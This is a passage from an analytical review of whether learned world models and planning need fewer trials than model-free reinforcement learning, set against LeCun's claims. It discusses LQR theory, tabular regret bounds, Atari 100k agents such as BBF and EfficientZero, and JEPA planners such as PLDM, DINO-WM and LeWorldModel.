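So many attempts would be impractical for a physical robot. Suppose each attempt at a task takes a minute, including putting everything back. The 61,000 attempts that produced most of the gain in Wang and colleagues' experiment would take one arm about six weeks of continuous operation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes would take ten years. Using more arms would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total wear or the number of accidents, and someone would have to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. LeCun's explanation therefore matters most for physical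 tasks, especially when a robot learns from scratch.

Of the possible remedies, the evidence best supports giving the robot a better starting point. A robot that had learned from recordings to succeed in 60% of its first attempts would get nearly a full bit of information from each further attempt, and might need far fewer of them. That is a strong reason to follow LeCun's advice to learn from observation first, whether the robot then searches for its actions or follows a policy.

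## Whether learning a model needs fewer trials

A learned model might save trials even for an agent that starts with an untrained network, because the agent can practise on predictions instead of acting. Researchers can test this by giving agents with and without a model the same amount of experience. In problems simple enough to analyse fully with mathematics, models save trials, sometimes a great many. In Atari games, model-free agents have come closer to matching agents with models than LeCun's first premise suggests, partly because the best model-free agents also learn to predict what comes next.

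### Steering a linear system

The clearest result in favour of models comes from linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + w_t$$

The cost is a quadratic function, such as the squared distance from a target. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares two ways to control such a system without knowing the matrices $A$ and $B$. The model-based method acts at random, estimates the matrices from the resulting transitions by least squares, and calculates the best feedback law for those estimates. The model-free method adds noise to its actions and adjusts the feedback law by policy gradient.

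Suppose the state has $n$ numbers, the action has $d$, and the agent makes $N$ attempts of $H$ steps each. For large $N$, the cost above the optimum shrinks at these rates:

| Method | Excess cost grows with | Attempts needed, relative to the first row, if $n=10$, $d=5$, $H=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | $nd/N$ | 1 |
| Policy gradient, given the exact advantage of each action | $d^2 n/N$ | 5 |
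| Policy gradient, given the exact value function as a baseline | $H d n^2/N$ | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, with effectively no baseline | $H^2 d n^3/N$ | 1,000,000 |

The last column ignores constant factors, so only its orders of magnitude are meaningful. The comparison is biased in favor of the policy gradient, because Tu and Recht supplied the advantage or value function, which a real agent would have to estimate from experience. They also proved that, for problems of this kind, no method that tries out linear feedback laws can improve on the model-based rate by more than a constant factor.

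LeCun's argument about information explains the gap well. Every transition provides $n$ numbers about the next state, all of which help to estimate the matrices, whereas the policy gradient mainly uses the costs from the same attempt.

The assumptions are strong, though. The system is exactly linear, actions carry no penalty, and one action can cancel everything predictable about the next state. Tu and Recht chose this case partly because policy gradient methods are guaranteed to reach the optimum there. The motion of a cup that sticks to the table and then suddenly slips isn't linear, and a linear model of it would stay wrong however much data the robot collected. Tu and Recht mention a rule of thumb among practitioners that model-free methods need more samples but end up performing better because they aren't limited by errors in a model.

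The winning method also does not search when it acts. It uses its model once, to calculate a feedback law, which is a policy. The result is therefore evidence for learning a model, but not for planning when acting.

### An exponential gap

*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger gap. It constructs a family of problems, each lasting $H$ steps, in which the number of attempts a model-based algorithm needs grows only as a polynomial in $H$. A model-free algorithm needs on the order of $2^H$ attempts, which is over a billion for 30 steps. With far fewer attempts, the model-free algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance, on some problem in the family, of returning a policy that falls short of the best by more than half the maximum reward.

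The proof relies on an unusual definition of "model-free". Under this definition, a model-free algorithm can see the state only through the scores that a fixed set of candidate value functions or policies gives to the available actions. For example, suppose a control panel has 30 dials, each of which follows its own simple rule. A model-based agent can watch the dials and learn the rules one at a time. An agent that sees only scores may be unable to tell two very different panels apart, in which case it has to try whole sequences of actions to find the one that works.

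Sun and colleagues point out that the model-based algorithm's speed relies on starting with a set of candidate models that includes the true one. This can be a much stronger assumption than starting with a set of value functions that includes the right one. They also show that a richer set of functions can reveal the state and remove the gap. In practice, an agent could fall outside their definition of model-free by training its network to predict future latent states, since it would then be learning from more than scores. Most RL researchers would still call that agent model-free, and the best-known model-free agent on Atari 100k is of this type.

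### Small problems, where the gap nearly closes

In a problem with a limited number of states and actions, an agent can store a separate number for each combination. Theorists usually measure learning in such problems by *regret*, which is how much less total reward the agent collects during training than the best policy would. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps per attempt and $T$ the total number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best model-based methods have a regret of about $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ once $T$ is large, and no method can do better in the worst case.

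Q-learning comes close to the optimum. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, added a bonus for actions that the agent had rarely tried, and proved that its regret is at most about $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$. For attempts of 100 steps, this bound is 10 times the optimum. Average regret falls only with the square root of the number of steps, so by these bounds Q-learning would need 100 times as many steps to reach the same average.

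How the agent explores can matter far more than that. The usual rule, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best and occasionally takes a random one. Jin and colleagues show that Q-learning with this rule can need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $H$. With two actions and 100 steps, their lower bound is around $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, attempts. Q-learning with the exploration bonus avoids this exponential growth without learning a model. Some of the inefficiency that LeCun attributes to learning from reward may therefore come from poor exploration.

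Later work closed the remaining gap for large amounts of data. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of Q-learning that reaches the optimal rate once $T$ exceeds roughly $SAH^{10}$. The previous method with the same low memory use needed $S^6A^4H^{28}$. Even the lower threshold is about 70 billion steps for a corridor of 10 cells with two actions and nine steps per attempt. The guarantee begins to apply only at that point, but the algorithm could do well long before then.

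The advantage of models is clearest when data are scarce. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviews three situations: an agent that can query a simulator at any state, one that learns by acting, and one that has only recordings. Model-based methods achieve the best possible rate in all three, even with very little data. According to *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021), standard Q-learning falls short of that rate, because the number of simulator samples it needs grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, compared with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ for the best possible methods. At $\gamma = 0.997$, the extra factor is about 333. A likely cause is that Q-learning bases its updates on whichever action looks best, and when estimates are noisy, it has often overrated that action. Chen and colleagues say it is still unknown whether any model-free method can match the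 best rate in every regime while still using less memory.

Tables like these cannot handle camera images. For a JEPA, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, derive a limit on how much planning suffers from imperfect training. If $R$ is the training error of the model in the worst case over actions, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the expected loss in the probability of reaching the goal with a plan of $H$ steps, then

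$$\mathcal{E} \le 2Hc\sqrt{R}$$

for some constant $c$. To plan twice as far with the same guarantee, the model's training error has to fall to a quarter. Their analysis also gives a reason to predict latent states and not pixels. A larger latent state loses less information but takes more data to learn, and predicting the whole image is the extreme case, with nothing lost and the greatest need for data.

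Cui and colleagues assume a deterministic world and modify the usual training loss. Their bound links good prediction to good planning, but it doesn't compare a JEPA with model-free RL, so it can't show which would need fewer trials.

### Ten cells in a row

A small example shows where a model's advantage comes from and how much of that advantage an agent can get without a model. An agent starts in the first of ten cells and receives a reward of 1 when it enters the tenth. All its estimates start at zero, the learning rate is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose every successful walk takes the direct nine-step route, and the agent applies the Q-learning update once after each step.

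On the first walk, the first eight updates change nothing, because each step leads to a cell whose value is still zero. After the ninth update, the estimate for stepping right from cell 9 is 1. On the second walk, the step right from cell 8 leads to cell 9, whose value is now 1, so the estimate for that step rises to 0.9. Each later walk gives one more cell, further back, a nonzero estimate, and the ninth walk raises the estimate at the start to $0.9^8$, or 0.43.

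If the agent stores its nine transitions in a replay buffer, it can keep learning from them after a single walk, without walking again. Replaying them from last to first carries the value all the way back in nine updates. Drawing them at random takes 81 updates on average, because the value has to move back nine steps, and the transition needed for each step takes an average of nine draws to come up.

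A model learned from the same walk would predict the same nine transitions, so it would save nothing further. The agent could even do without replay if it added up the actual rewards over several steps before relying on an estimate, a technique called multi-step returns:

| Method | Successful walks before value reaches the start |
|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 9 |
| Q-learning with three-step returns | 3 |
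| Q-learning with returns of nine or more steps | 1 |
| One-step Q-learning with enough replay | 1 |
| Planning with a model learned from the walk | 1 |

The table leaves out the steps an agent takes before it first succeeds. An agent that moves left or right at random, and stays put when it bumps into the left-hand wall, takes 90 steps on average to reach the end. Replay can't shorten this search, because there is no success to replay yet. A model might shorten it if the agent used the model to head for places it had not yet visited.

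### What a model adds to a memory

In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides argue that if an agent uses a model only for states and actions in its records, a model that reproduces the recorded transitions perfectly gives the same updates as replaying them, so a model with errors should be no better than replay. In a simple grid world, they found that Q-learning with replay and a Dyna agent with a learned model improved at similar rates as the number of updates per real step increased.

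Training on a model's predictions can even make the estimates diverge. In a simple example, two states have estimated values $w$ and $2w$, where $w$ is a single adjustable weight. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. The agent keeps updating the first state, and its model keeps predicting that the second comes next. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each update pulls $w$ towards $0.99 \times 2w$, which is nearly twice its current value. Starting from 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight is over 100 after 50 updates. This can happen even if the model is correct, because the agent never directly updates the second state, and those updates would have pulled the weight back down. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that uniform replay of complete attempts avoids this problem when an agent uses a linear function to estimate the value of its behaviour.

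A model becomes more useful than a memory when the agent is in a state it has never seen, because no recording starts there but the model can still predict what different actions would do. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this in a grid of four connected rooms. Their agent learned a table of transitions, searched a few steps ahead, and used Q-learning's estimates to judge the cells at the end of the search. Searching further ahead reduced the number of steps it needed to complete 100 attempts.

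Errors do less lasting damage when an agent uses the model only to choose actions. If the model predicts a shortcut through a wall, the agent walks into the wall, and the collision gives it the experience needed to correct the model. If the agent had instead trained on the imaginary shortcut, the mistake would have gone into its value function. This is good support for LeCun's stronger claim that an agent should search while it acts, although a collision does much more harm in a car than in a grid world.

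### From SimPLe to BBF

Atari 100k, which allows two hours of play per game, has been the main test of these ideas. SimPLe, a model-based agent from 2019, learned to predict video frames and trained its policy entirely on predicted play. It did well compared with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. But Rainbow's developers had tuned it for 50 million actions, while SimPLe took about 100,000, so the result was weaker evidence for models than it first appeared.

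Van Hasselt and colleagues adjusted Rainbow for the shorter test. They had it update after every action instead of every fourth, start learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and use 20-step returns instead of three-step ones. Rainbow matched SimPLe's final median score after 70,000 actions, scored about 25% higher at 100,000, and beat it on 17 of the 26 games. It learned from 3.2 million replayed transitions, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million predicted ones. But SimPLe still had the best scores on half of the games in the final version of its paper, according to *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021), so the comparison depended partly on the version and settings of each agent.

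The 15.2 million predictions show that such agents still learn by trial and error, although *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that they do it inside the model. The model does not make learning from reward itself more efficient.

Model-based agents took the lead again in 2021, when EfficientZero became the first agent to exceed average human performance on this test. BBF, which has no model to search, matched it two years later. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is average human performance. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, so a few very easy games can't dominate it.

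| Agent | How it uses predictions of the future | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, enhanced | Not at all | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| SPR | To train its encoder | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| MR.Q | To train its encoder | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| DreamerV3 | To train its policy on imagined play | 1.25 | 0.54 |
| BBF | To train its encoder | 2.25 | 1.05 |

The first four rows come from *NASDAQ* (2026), which takes DreamerV3's results from the original DreamerV3 paper. The last row comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). The choice of average can change the order, since MR.Q is well ahead of SPR by the mean but slightly behind it by the interquartile mean. BBF leads this group by a wide margin by both averages.

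BBF's result is a serious problem for the simplest version of LeCun's first premise. A model-free agent with no prior training reached roughly the average human score after about as much play as the human tester had. But its median score was 0.917, so it stayed below the human average in at least half of the games. The benchmark also leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory, where reward alone would give an agent much less to learn from. Playing a video game is also not the kind of physical skill LeCun has in mind.

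### What is in the recipe

BBF learns from prediction as well as reward, so its result can't be credited to reward alone. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, list the training objective of SPR (Self-Predictive Representations) as one of BBF's ingredients. Under this objective, the agent learns to predict the latent states that will follow its actions. This is very close to how a JEPA learns, but BBF uses the predictions only to improve its encoder, not to choose actions.

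The other ingredients do not involve a world model. BBF has a larger network than earlier agents and updates it more often. It periodically resets part of the network and shrinks its weights to prevent overfitting. It also changes the length of its multi-step returns during training and gives more weight to distant rewards.

Feigenbaum and colleagues show how much such choices matter. With two updates per action instead of BBF's usual eight, their copy of BBF had an interquartile mean of 0.84. Making its network about five times larger reduced the score to 0.72. When they divided a similar number of parameters among five separate networks and averaged the estimates, the score rose to 0.96. The improvement over the original is modest, since the averaged version beat it on only 15 of the 26 games and took about eight times as much computation. But the two larger versions had the same experience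 and used predictions in the same way, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.96 came from how the parameters were arranged.

### The recent leaders

No single agent is established as the current best on Atari 100k, because researchers tend to compare agents of the same type. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named EfficientZero V2, a successor to EfficientZero that searches before every action, as the best agent on the benchmark. The paper left it out of its comparison to be fair to agents that don't search. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared variants of BBF with one another.

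Agents that train on imagined play still improve clearly when their models get better. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common fault in models that predict an image piece by piece, in which objects duplicate, vanish or turn into something else. Its method lets the model copy pieces from the previous frame instead of generating all of them again. An agent using this method beat the previous best agent of its type on Atari 100k.

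Their most informative test used Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game. They ran the same world model with and without the copying step, using the same settings. After 500,000 actions, the agent with copying earned 63.1% of the available reward, and the agent without it earned 54.3%. After a million actions, the figures were 72.5% and 68.6%. Since nothing else had changed, more consistent predictions must have allowed the policy to learn faster. Human experts averaged 65.0%, though they unlocked the game's achievements more reliably.

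But a high score doesn't guarantee a good model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tests this by freezing an agent's finished world model, training a new policy inside it from scratch, and then testing that policy in the real game. An agent's model needs to be accurate only in the situations its own policy encounters. A new policy will try other things, and the model may predict the ball's movement wrongly there. As the title suggests, a strong Pong player can have a weak model. This matters for LeCun because he wants one model to serve many tasks.

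The test is also a useful measure of computing time. On one graphics card, it took under seven hours per game for DreamerV3, including the time to train the original agent, and more than 16 days for DIAMOND, an agent whose model generates detailed images.

### Search while acting, or search while training

EfficientZero V2, like MuZero, searches when it acts and also trains its policy on the results of its searches. Its lead could come from the search itself or from the better training targets the search provides, so the lead doesn't settle whether an agent should search when it acts.

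Jessica Hamrick and colleagues separated the two in 2021 by altering and removing parts of MuZero on control tasks, Atari games and a small version of Go. They concluded that planning helped most during training, by giving the policy better targets and leading the agent to more useful experience. Shallow, simple searches did as well as elaborate ones except on the tasks that needed the most careful reasoning, and planning alone was not enough for the agent to generalise well to new situations. MuZero's developers had similarly found that the trained system played Atari well with a single simulation.

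Work on simulated robots supports the same conclusion. TD-MPC2 learns a latent model and uses it to plan with MPPI before each action. MR.Q also trains its encoder to predict the next latent state and the reward, much as a model-based agent would, but it chooses actions with an ordinary policy. Its developers, most of them at Meta, reported in 2025 that it was competitive with TD-MPC2 on standard control tasks. An agent therefore seems able to get much of the benefit of learning a model without planning.

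### Dividing the credit

Better training recipes account for the largest share of the improvement on Atari 100k since 2019. The interquartile mean tripled from 0.35 with the enhanced Rainbow to 1.05 with BBF, without imagined play or search. Imagined play accounts for a smaller gain, with DreamerV3 scoring 0.54. These scores come from different papers and implementations, so the differences between them only roughly measure what each technique contributes. Prediction also fits both categories, since it is part of BBF's recipe and the core of every world model.

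The case for learning a model is stronger in theory, especially when data are scarce, and the Craftax experiment shows that improving a model can reduce the number of real trials needed. Both support LeCun's more modest claim that agents should learn by prediction and rely less on reward. There is less support for searching at the moment of action, because the model-based methods in the theorems on linear systems and small problems use their models to calculate a policy, and MuZero gained most from planning during training.

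These tests may underestimate planning, though, because they train and test an agent on the same game with the same reward. After enough practice, a policy can learn whatever a search would have found. Chen and colleagues also note that an agent could reuse its model on other tasks, an advantage that an Atari 100k score doesn't measure.

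## What planning achieves on data without rewards

LeCun's case should be strongest when an agent has only recordings without rewards and is given its task after training, so it can't practise the task in advance. In these conditions, JEPA planners have handled new layouts better than the policies they were compared with and needed less data. But a model-free policy beat the planner when good recordings were plentiful, and policies trained by imitation still lead in robot manipulation.

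### Six methods in two rooms

Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM, their JEPA planner, with five methods that train a policy. They generated 23 datasets in two simulated navigation settings. In the first, a dot starts in one of two rooms and has 200 steps to reach a goal in the other through a single door. It succeeds if it finishes within 1.4 pixels of the goal on a 64-by-64 image.

Four of the rivals train goal-conditioned policies. GCBC imitates the action that a recorded agent took on its way to a given state. GCIQL is a form of Q-learning. HIQL adds a second policy that chooses subgoals, and CRL learns which states tend to lead to which goals. The fifth rival, HILP, first learns a latent space in which the distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them. These distances take account of walls, which PLDM's don't necessarily do. HILP then trains a policy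 to move in any requested direction in that space, and reaches a goal by moving towards it.

The first column of results below comes from 3 million recorded steps of good quality, meaning about 30,000 recordings in which the dot mostly kept to one direction. For the second column, Sobal and colleagues used the same amount of data but confined each recording to one room, so none showed the dot passing through the door.

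| Method | Success with good data | Success with no crossings in the data |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

PLDM came last on good data, behind even plain imitation. Sobal and colleagues suspect that it benefits less from skilful recordings because it learns only what actions do, which it can learn almost as well from clumsy ones. On data without crossings, PLDM came second, but its 8-point lead over HIQL is smaller than the standard deviation across HIQL's training runs, which was 13.8 points.

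HILP's results count against LeCun's strong claim. HILP learned from the same reward-free recordings as PLDM and combined parts of them into a route that no single recording contained, using a policy, with no world model or search.

### Small datasets, new mazes and a chase

With only a few thousand recorded steps, the equivalent of a few dozen recordings of the usual length, PLDM succeeded almost half the time, more often than any other method. HILP needed more data than the other model-free methods to reach a perfect success rate.

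Poor recordings also hurt PLDM less than they hurt the goal-conditioned policies. In one test, Sobal and colleagues cut the recordings to 16 steps, although the longest journeys take about 90. In another, the recorded dot moved at random and seldom got far from its starting point. Goal-conditioned methods train on pairs of states from the same recording, so in both tests they had hardly any distant goals to train on. A world model only has to learn what each step does, and the planner can then join the steps. HILP also performed well on both kinds of data.

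The clearest result in PLDM's favour came from the second setting, a set of small mazes on a four-by-four grid. Sobal and colleagues trained each method on a million steps of random movement, spread across 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, and tested it on 40 new ones. PLDM succeeded even after training on five layouts, while the other methods failed, and failed more often as the test layouts became less like the training ones. The mazes themselves weren't too hard, since all six methods succeeded at least 97% of the time when trained and tested on a single layout.

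In the last test, the dot from the two-room setting had to escape a pursuer that always took the shortest path towards it. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost in PLDM's planner and the direction followed by HILP's policy. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept further from the pursuer. They left out the four goal-conditioned methods, which can only approach a state. This limitation comes from specifying a task as a state to reach, and HILP avoids it while still using a policy.

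These results support LeCun's fourth premise, that an agent with a world model can find actions for a new task by search. But parts of the study's design may have favored PLDM. The rival methods mostly used the default settings from their public code, whereas Maes and colleagues say that PLDM's loss weights were tuned extensively for each environment and dataset. In the mazes, PLDM also used a convolutional predictor, which applies the same local rule everywhere on the map, so it predicts that a wall in a new place will block the dot just as a familiar wall did. Forty layouts is also a small training set for a policy that must learn to interpret maps.

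Sobal, LeCun and their colleagues ran all the study's experiments in simple navigation settings, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to physical robots. They still expect their conclusions about data quality to hold, because many recent methods failed even in these settings.

### Rewards withheld from reward-based methods

In *DINO-WM*, another paper LeCun co-wrote, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) moved from navigation to pushing and shaping objects. Their planner uses image features from DINOv2, an encoder already trained on a huge collection of pictures, and learns only to predict how those features change after each action. They tested it on six simulated tasks, giving it each goal as a photograph-like image. The table gives success rates over 50 attempts on the four tasks scored as pass or fail.

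| World model | Maze | Wall with a door | Two-joint arm | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the other two tasks, arranging a rope and gathering loose particles into a square, DINO-WM also finished closest to the goal.

The table compares world models with one another, so its large gaps don't show that planning beats RL. Zhou and colleagues trained all the models on their own recordings without rewards, then used each one for MPC. DreamerV3 normally acts with a policy trained on predicted rewards, and TD-MPC2 relies on rewards to learn what its latent state should contain, which is why it scored zero. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun also co-authored,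 acknowledges that DINO-WM's advantage held when the other models were deprived of rewards. The experiment is a fair test of which model learns most from reward-free recordings, and it shows that methods built around reward can fail badly without it.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the scene between training and testing. When they moved the wall and its door, DINO-WM still succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 76% for DreamerV3. After training on four object shapes, it succeeded only 34% of the time at pushing objects of new shapes, though the next best score was 18%. A wall blocks movement the same way wherever it stands, but a new shape slides and turns differently, so predicting its motion requires physical knowledge that the training recordings didn't contain.

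The pretrained encoder, DINOv2, accounts for much of the main result. It can describe an image with one list of numbers for each patch or one list for the whole image. Planning succeeded on 90% of the Push-T attempts with the patch lists and on 44% with the single list, which discarded spatial details that pushing requires.

### LeWorldModel and a less flattering rerun

LeWorldModel, from Maes and colleagues, also uses a single list of only 192 numbers per image. It reached 96% on Push-T, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. The test covered three training runs of each model on the same 50 problems. A short description can therefore be enough if the encoder learns from recordings of the task.

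Recordings without rewards can still come from experts or from agents trained with rewards. Maes and colleagues describe the Push-T recordings, which they reused from the DINO-WM experiments, as 20,000 expert episodes. For the two-joint arm, they collected 10,000 recordings from a policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard RL algorithm. The arm recordings contain no rewards, but the policy that produced them learned from rewards. Maes and colleagues require only that the recordings cover the environment well, not that the behaviour in them be skilful. Still, results that depend on experience supplied by RL can't show that an agent could do without RL altogether.

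The test problems were also close to the training data. Maes and colleagues picked a random moment in a recording as the start and a moment 25 steps later in the same recording as the goal. The planner had 50 steps to reach it, while a typical Push-T recording lasts 196 steps. These conditions would strongly favor a policy that imitated the recordings. Maes and colleagues trained an imitation policy and two offline RL methods on the same data, which makes their set-up fairer to RL than DINO-WM's, but their discussion of the results covers only the other planners.

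For *Delta-JEPA* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel and PLDM as baselines for their own method and tested each on 500 problems per task. The table shows their results beside the original ones, which *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists for comparison with its own model.

| Task | LeWorldModel, original | LeWorldModel, retrained | PLDM, original test | PLDM, retrained |
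|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 87% | 74.9% | 97% | 93.7% |
| Two-joint arm | 86% | 79.9% | 78% | 64.3% |
| Push-T | 96% | 84.5% | 78% | 76.1% |
| Moving a cube | 74% | 64.1% | 65% | 57.3% |

Every score fell, but LeWorldModel still beat PLDM on the same three tasks and lost to it in the two rooms. Luck in choosing 50 test problems probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because a planner that solves 84.5% of Push-T problems in the long run would solve 48 or more out of 50 only about 1% of the time. Training may explain part of it, since *Delta-JEPA* trained for 50 passes through the data and Maes and colleagues for 10. LeWorldModel is also sensitive to its settings. When Maes and colleagues removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor during training to prevent overfitting, success on Push-T fell from 96% to 78%, the same as PLDM's.

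PLDM scores much higher in the two rooms here than the 79.6% in its own paper because the later test is easier. In that test, the goal is 25 steps away, and the recordings come from a program that walks to the door and then to its target. A success rate for one of these planners means little without the length of the task and the source of the data.

### What the latent state leaves out

A latent state can stay varied and still lack information a planner needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes one such failure, "physical representation laziness", in which the encoder avoids collapse but omits physical variables that matter for prediction and planning. The paper's remedy is to train the model on physical measurements as well, which helped most when data were limited.

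Liu, Huang and colleagues tested a similar remedy. They took a JEPA trained with an action term like PLDM's and trained it to recover measured positions and velocities too. Success rose on all four of LeWorldModel's tasks, from 63% to 85% with the two-joint arm and from 83% to 98% on Push-T. The planner didn't need the measurements after training.

This weakens LeCun's third premise a little. The extra training used no reward, but it used labels for the quantities that matter. A simulator provides those labels automatically. A real robot can read its own joint angles, but someone would have to track the position of every object it handles.

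Velocity is an especially clear omission. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, point out that a sharp picture of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing looks the same whether the pendulum is moving left, moving right or hanging still. If a JEPA encodes one frame at a time and predicts the next frame from it, the best predictor under squared error is

$$f^*(z,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[z_{t+1} \mid z_t = z,\; a_t = a\right]$$

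an average over all the velocities that the picture allows. If half the recorded pendulums were moving left and half right, the prediction is something like a pendulum that stays at the bottom. A goal image has the same defect, since it can't distinguish arriving at a place and stopping from passing through it at speed.

Zhou and colleagues found that DINO-WM predicted motion better from three recent frames than from one, and LeWorldModel's predictor also takes three frames on most tasks. But the goal and each training target are still single frames. *Frozen in a Frame* tested the released LeWorldModel networks and found that a linear readout recovered positions almost perfectly but velocities no better than chance, even from three consecutive latent states.

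Other measurements suggest that the models capture some information about velocity. With a nonlinear readout on the cube task, Maes and colleagues found a correlation between predicted and real joint velocities of 0.39 for LeWorldModel and 0.85 for DINO-WM. The recorded arm followed a fixed routine in that task, so the readout could probably infer some of the arm's speed from its pose. That inference would fail if the arm behaved differently.

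*Frozen in a Frame* also started LeWorldModel from pairs of Push-T scenes that differed only in the direction of movement. The model predicted the right direction 47.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The test was harsh because the model's training data contained no coasting objects. Standard Push-T damps motion so heavily that objects do not coast, and the researchers had to remove the damping to run the test.

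A better test is whether adding velocity improves planning, and it did on tasks with real momentum. With a separate code for motion, computed from the last few frames, the planner finished 55% closer to its target on a pendulum task and 64% closer when balancing a pole on a cart than a planner whose model predicted from the current frame alone. The motion code made no difference on Push-T, so high scores there are weak evidence of how well a planner would do at tasks such as catching a ball or setting down a full cup without a jolt.

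An encoder can also include too much. LeCun expects a JEPA to ignore irrelevant appearance, but training doesn't guarantee this. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, feed a model a clean recording and an altered copy, for example a blurred one, and predict the results of the same actions from both. Suppose a plan ends at $x$ according to the clean images and at $\tilde x$ according to the altered ones, and the goal is $g$. If the cost is the squared distance to the goal, the alteration can change it by at most

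$$|\tilde C - C| \le \lVert x - \tilde x \rVert \left(\lVert x - g \rVert + \lVert \tilde x - g \rVert\right)$$

Suppose a plan should end 1 unit from the goal, but blurring the input makes the model predict 1.2. The plan's cost, which is the squared distance, rises from 1 to 1.44. If another plan costs 1.3 with or without the blur, the planner switches to that worse plan although nothing in the world has changed. In experiments on four control tasks, the gap between predictions with and without an alteration was a useful guide to how much the alteration changed the costs. A small gap isn't enough to show that a model is good, because a collapsed encoder, which represents every state the same way, would have no gap. An and colleagues therefore also check that the model keeps different states apart.

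### Scoring the wrong moment

A planner can fail even when its latent state contains all the information it needs. LeWorldModel scores a plan by where it ends. This was reasonable in the original experiments, because the agent carried out the whole plan before making another. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied what happens when the agent carries out only the first part of each plan, as is usual in MPC.

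Suppose the goal is three units away, the agent can move one unit per step, and each plan has five steps. The plans (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) both end at the goal, so both count as optimal. If the agent carries out two steps and then replans, the first plan moves it two units closer, while the second leaves it where it started. The agent could keep choosing plans like the second and never move, even though the model's predictions are all correct.

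Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the plan at the last step the agent would actually carry out fixed planning on Push-T and in the two rooms. Adding up the cost over all the steps, as PLDM does, fixed planning on much of the wider set of tasks. A researcher who saw only the original failures might have blamed the world model and trained a new one unnecessarily.

Neither repair was enough when the agent had to move away from its goal first. On a version of the two-room task with the door far from the direct route, the best planner that relied on a single latent cost succeeded 26.5% of the time. With waypoints and a local controller to reach them, success rose to between 78.8% and 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest match from the recordings also performed well, so the gain doesn't show that sophisticated planning was necessary.

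Failures can come from the encoder, the predictor, the search or the strictness of the task, so a success rate alone is a poor guide to what needs fixing. *VIScore* combines measurements of all four into one score, which had a correlation of 0.90 with real success rates. Computing the score took about seven seconds per model and did not require running the planner.

### Against robot policies

The strongest rivals to planning on real robots are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers train VLAs mainly to imitate human operators, normally without rewards, so comparing a planner with a VLA tests LeCun's preference for planning but not his objection to RL.

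According to Terver and colleagues, V-JEPA 2's planner did outperform one VLA on a real robot arm, beating the 2024 policy Octo at moving objects towards goal images. This was an achievement for a model that had not trained in the test labs. But Octo is no longer among the strongest policies, and people had done some of the planning. They had divided the longer tasks into steps and supplied an image for each, so the planner could always move directly towards the next image. In the experiments with hierarchical planners, the same world model never completed a pick-and-place task from the final image alone.

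Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, favour planning, but they concede that vision-language-action models (VLAs) such as the RT and π series have reached the state of the art in manipulation.

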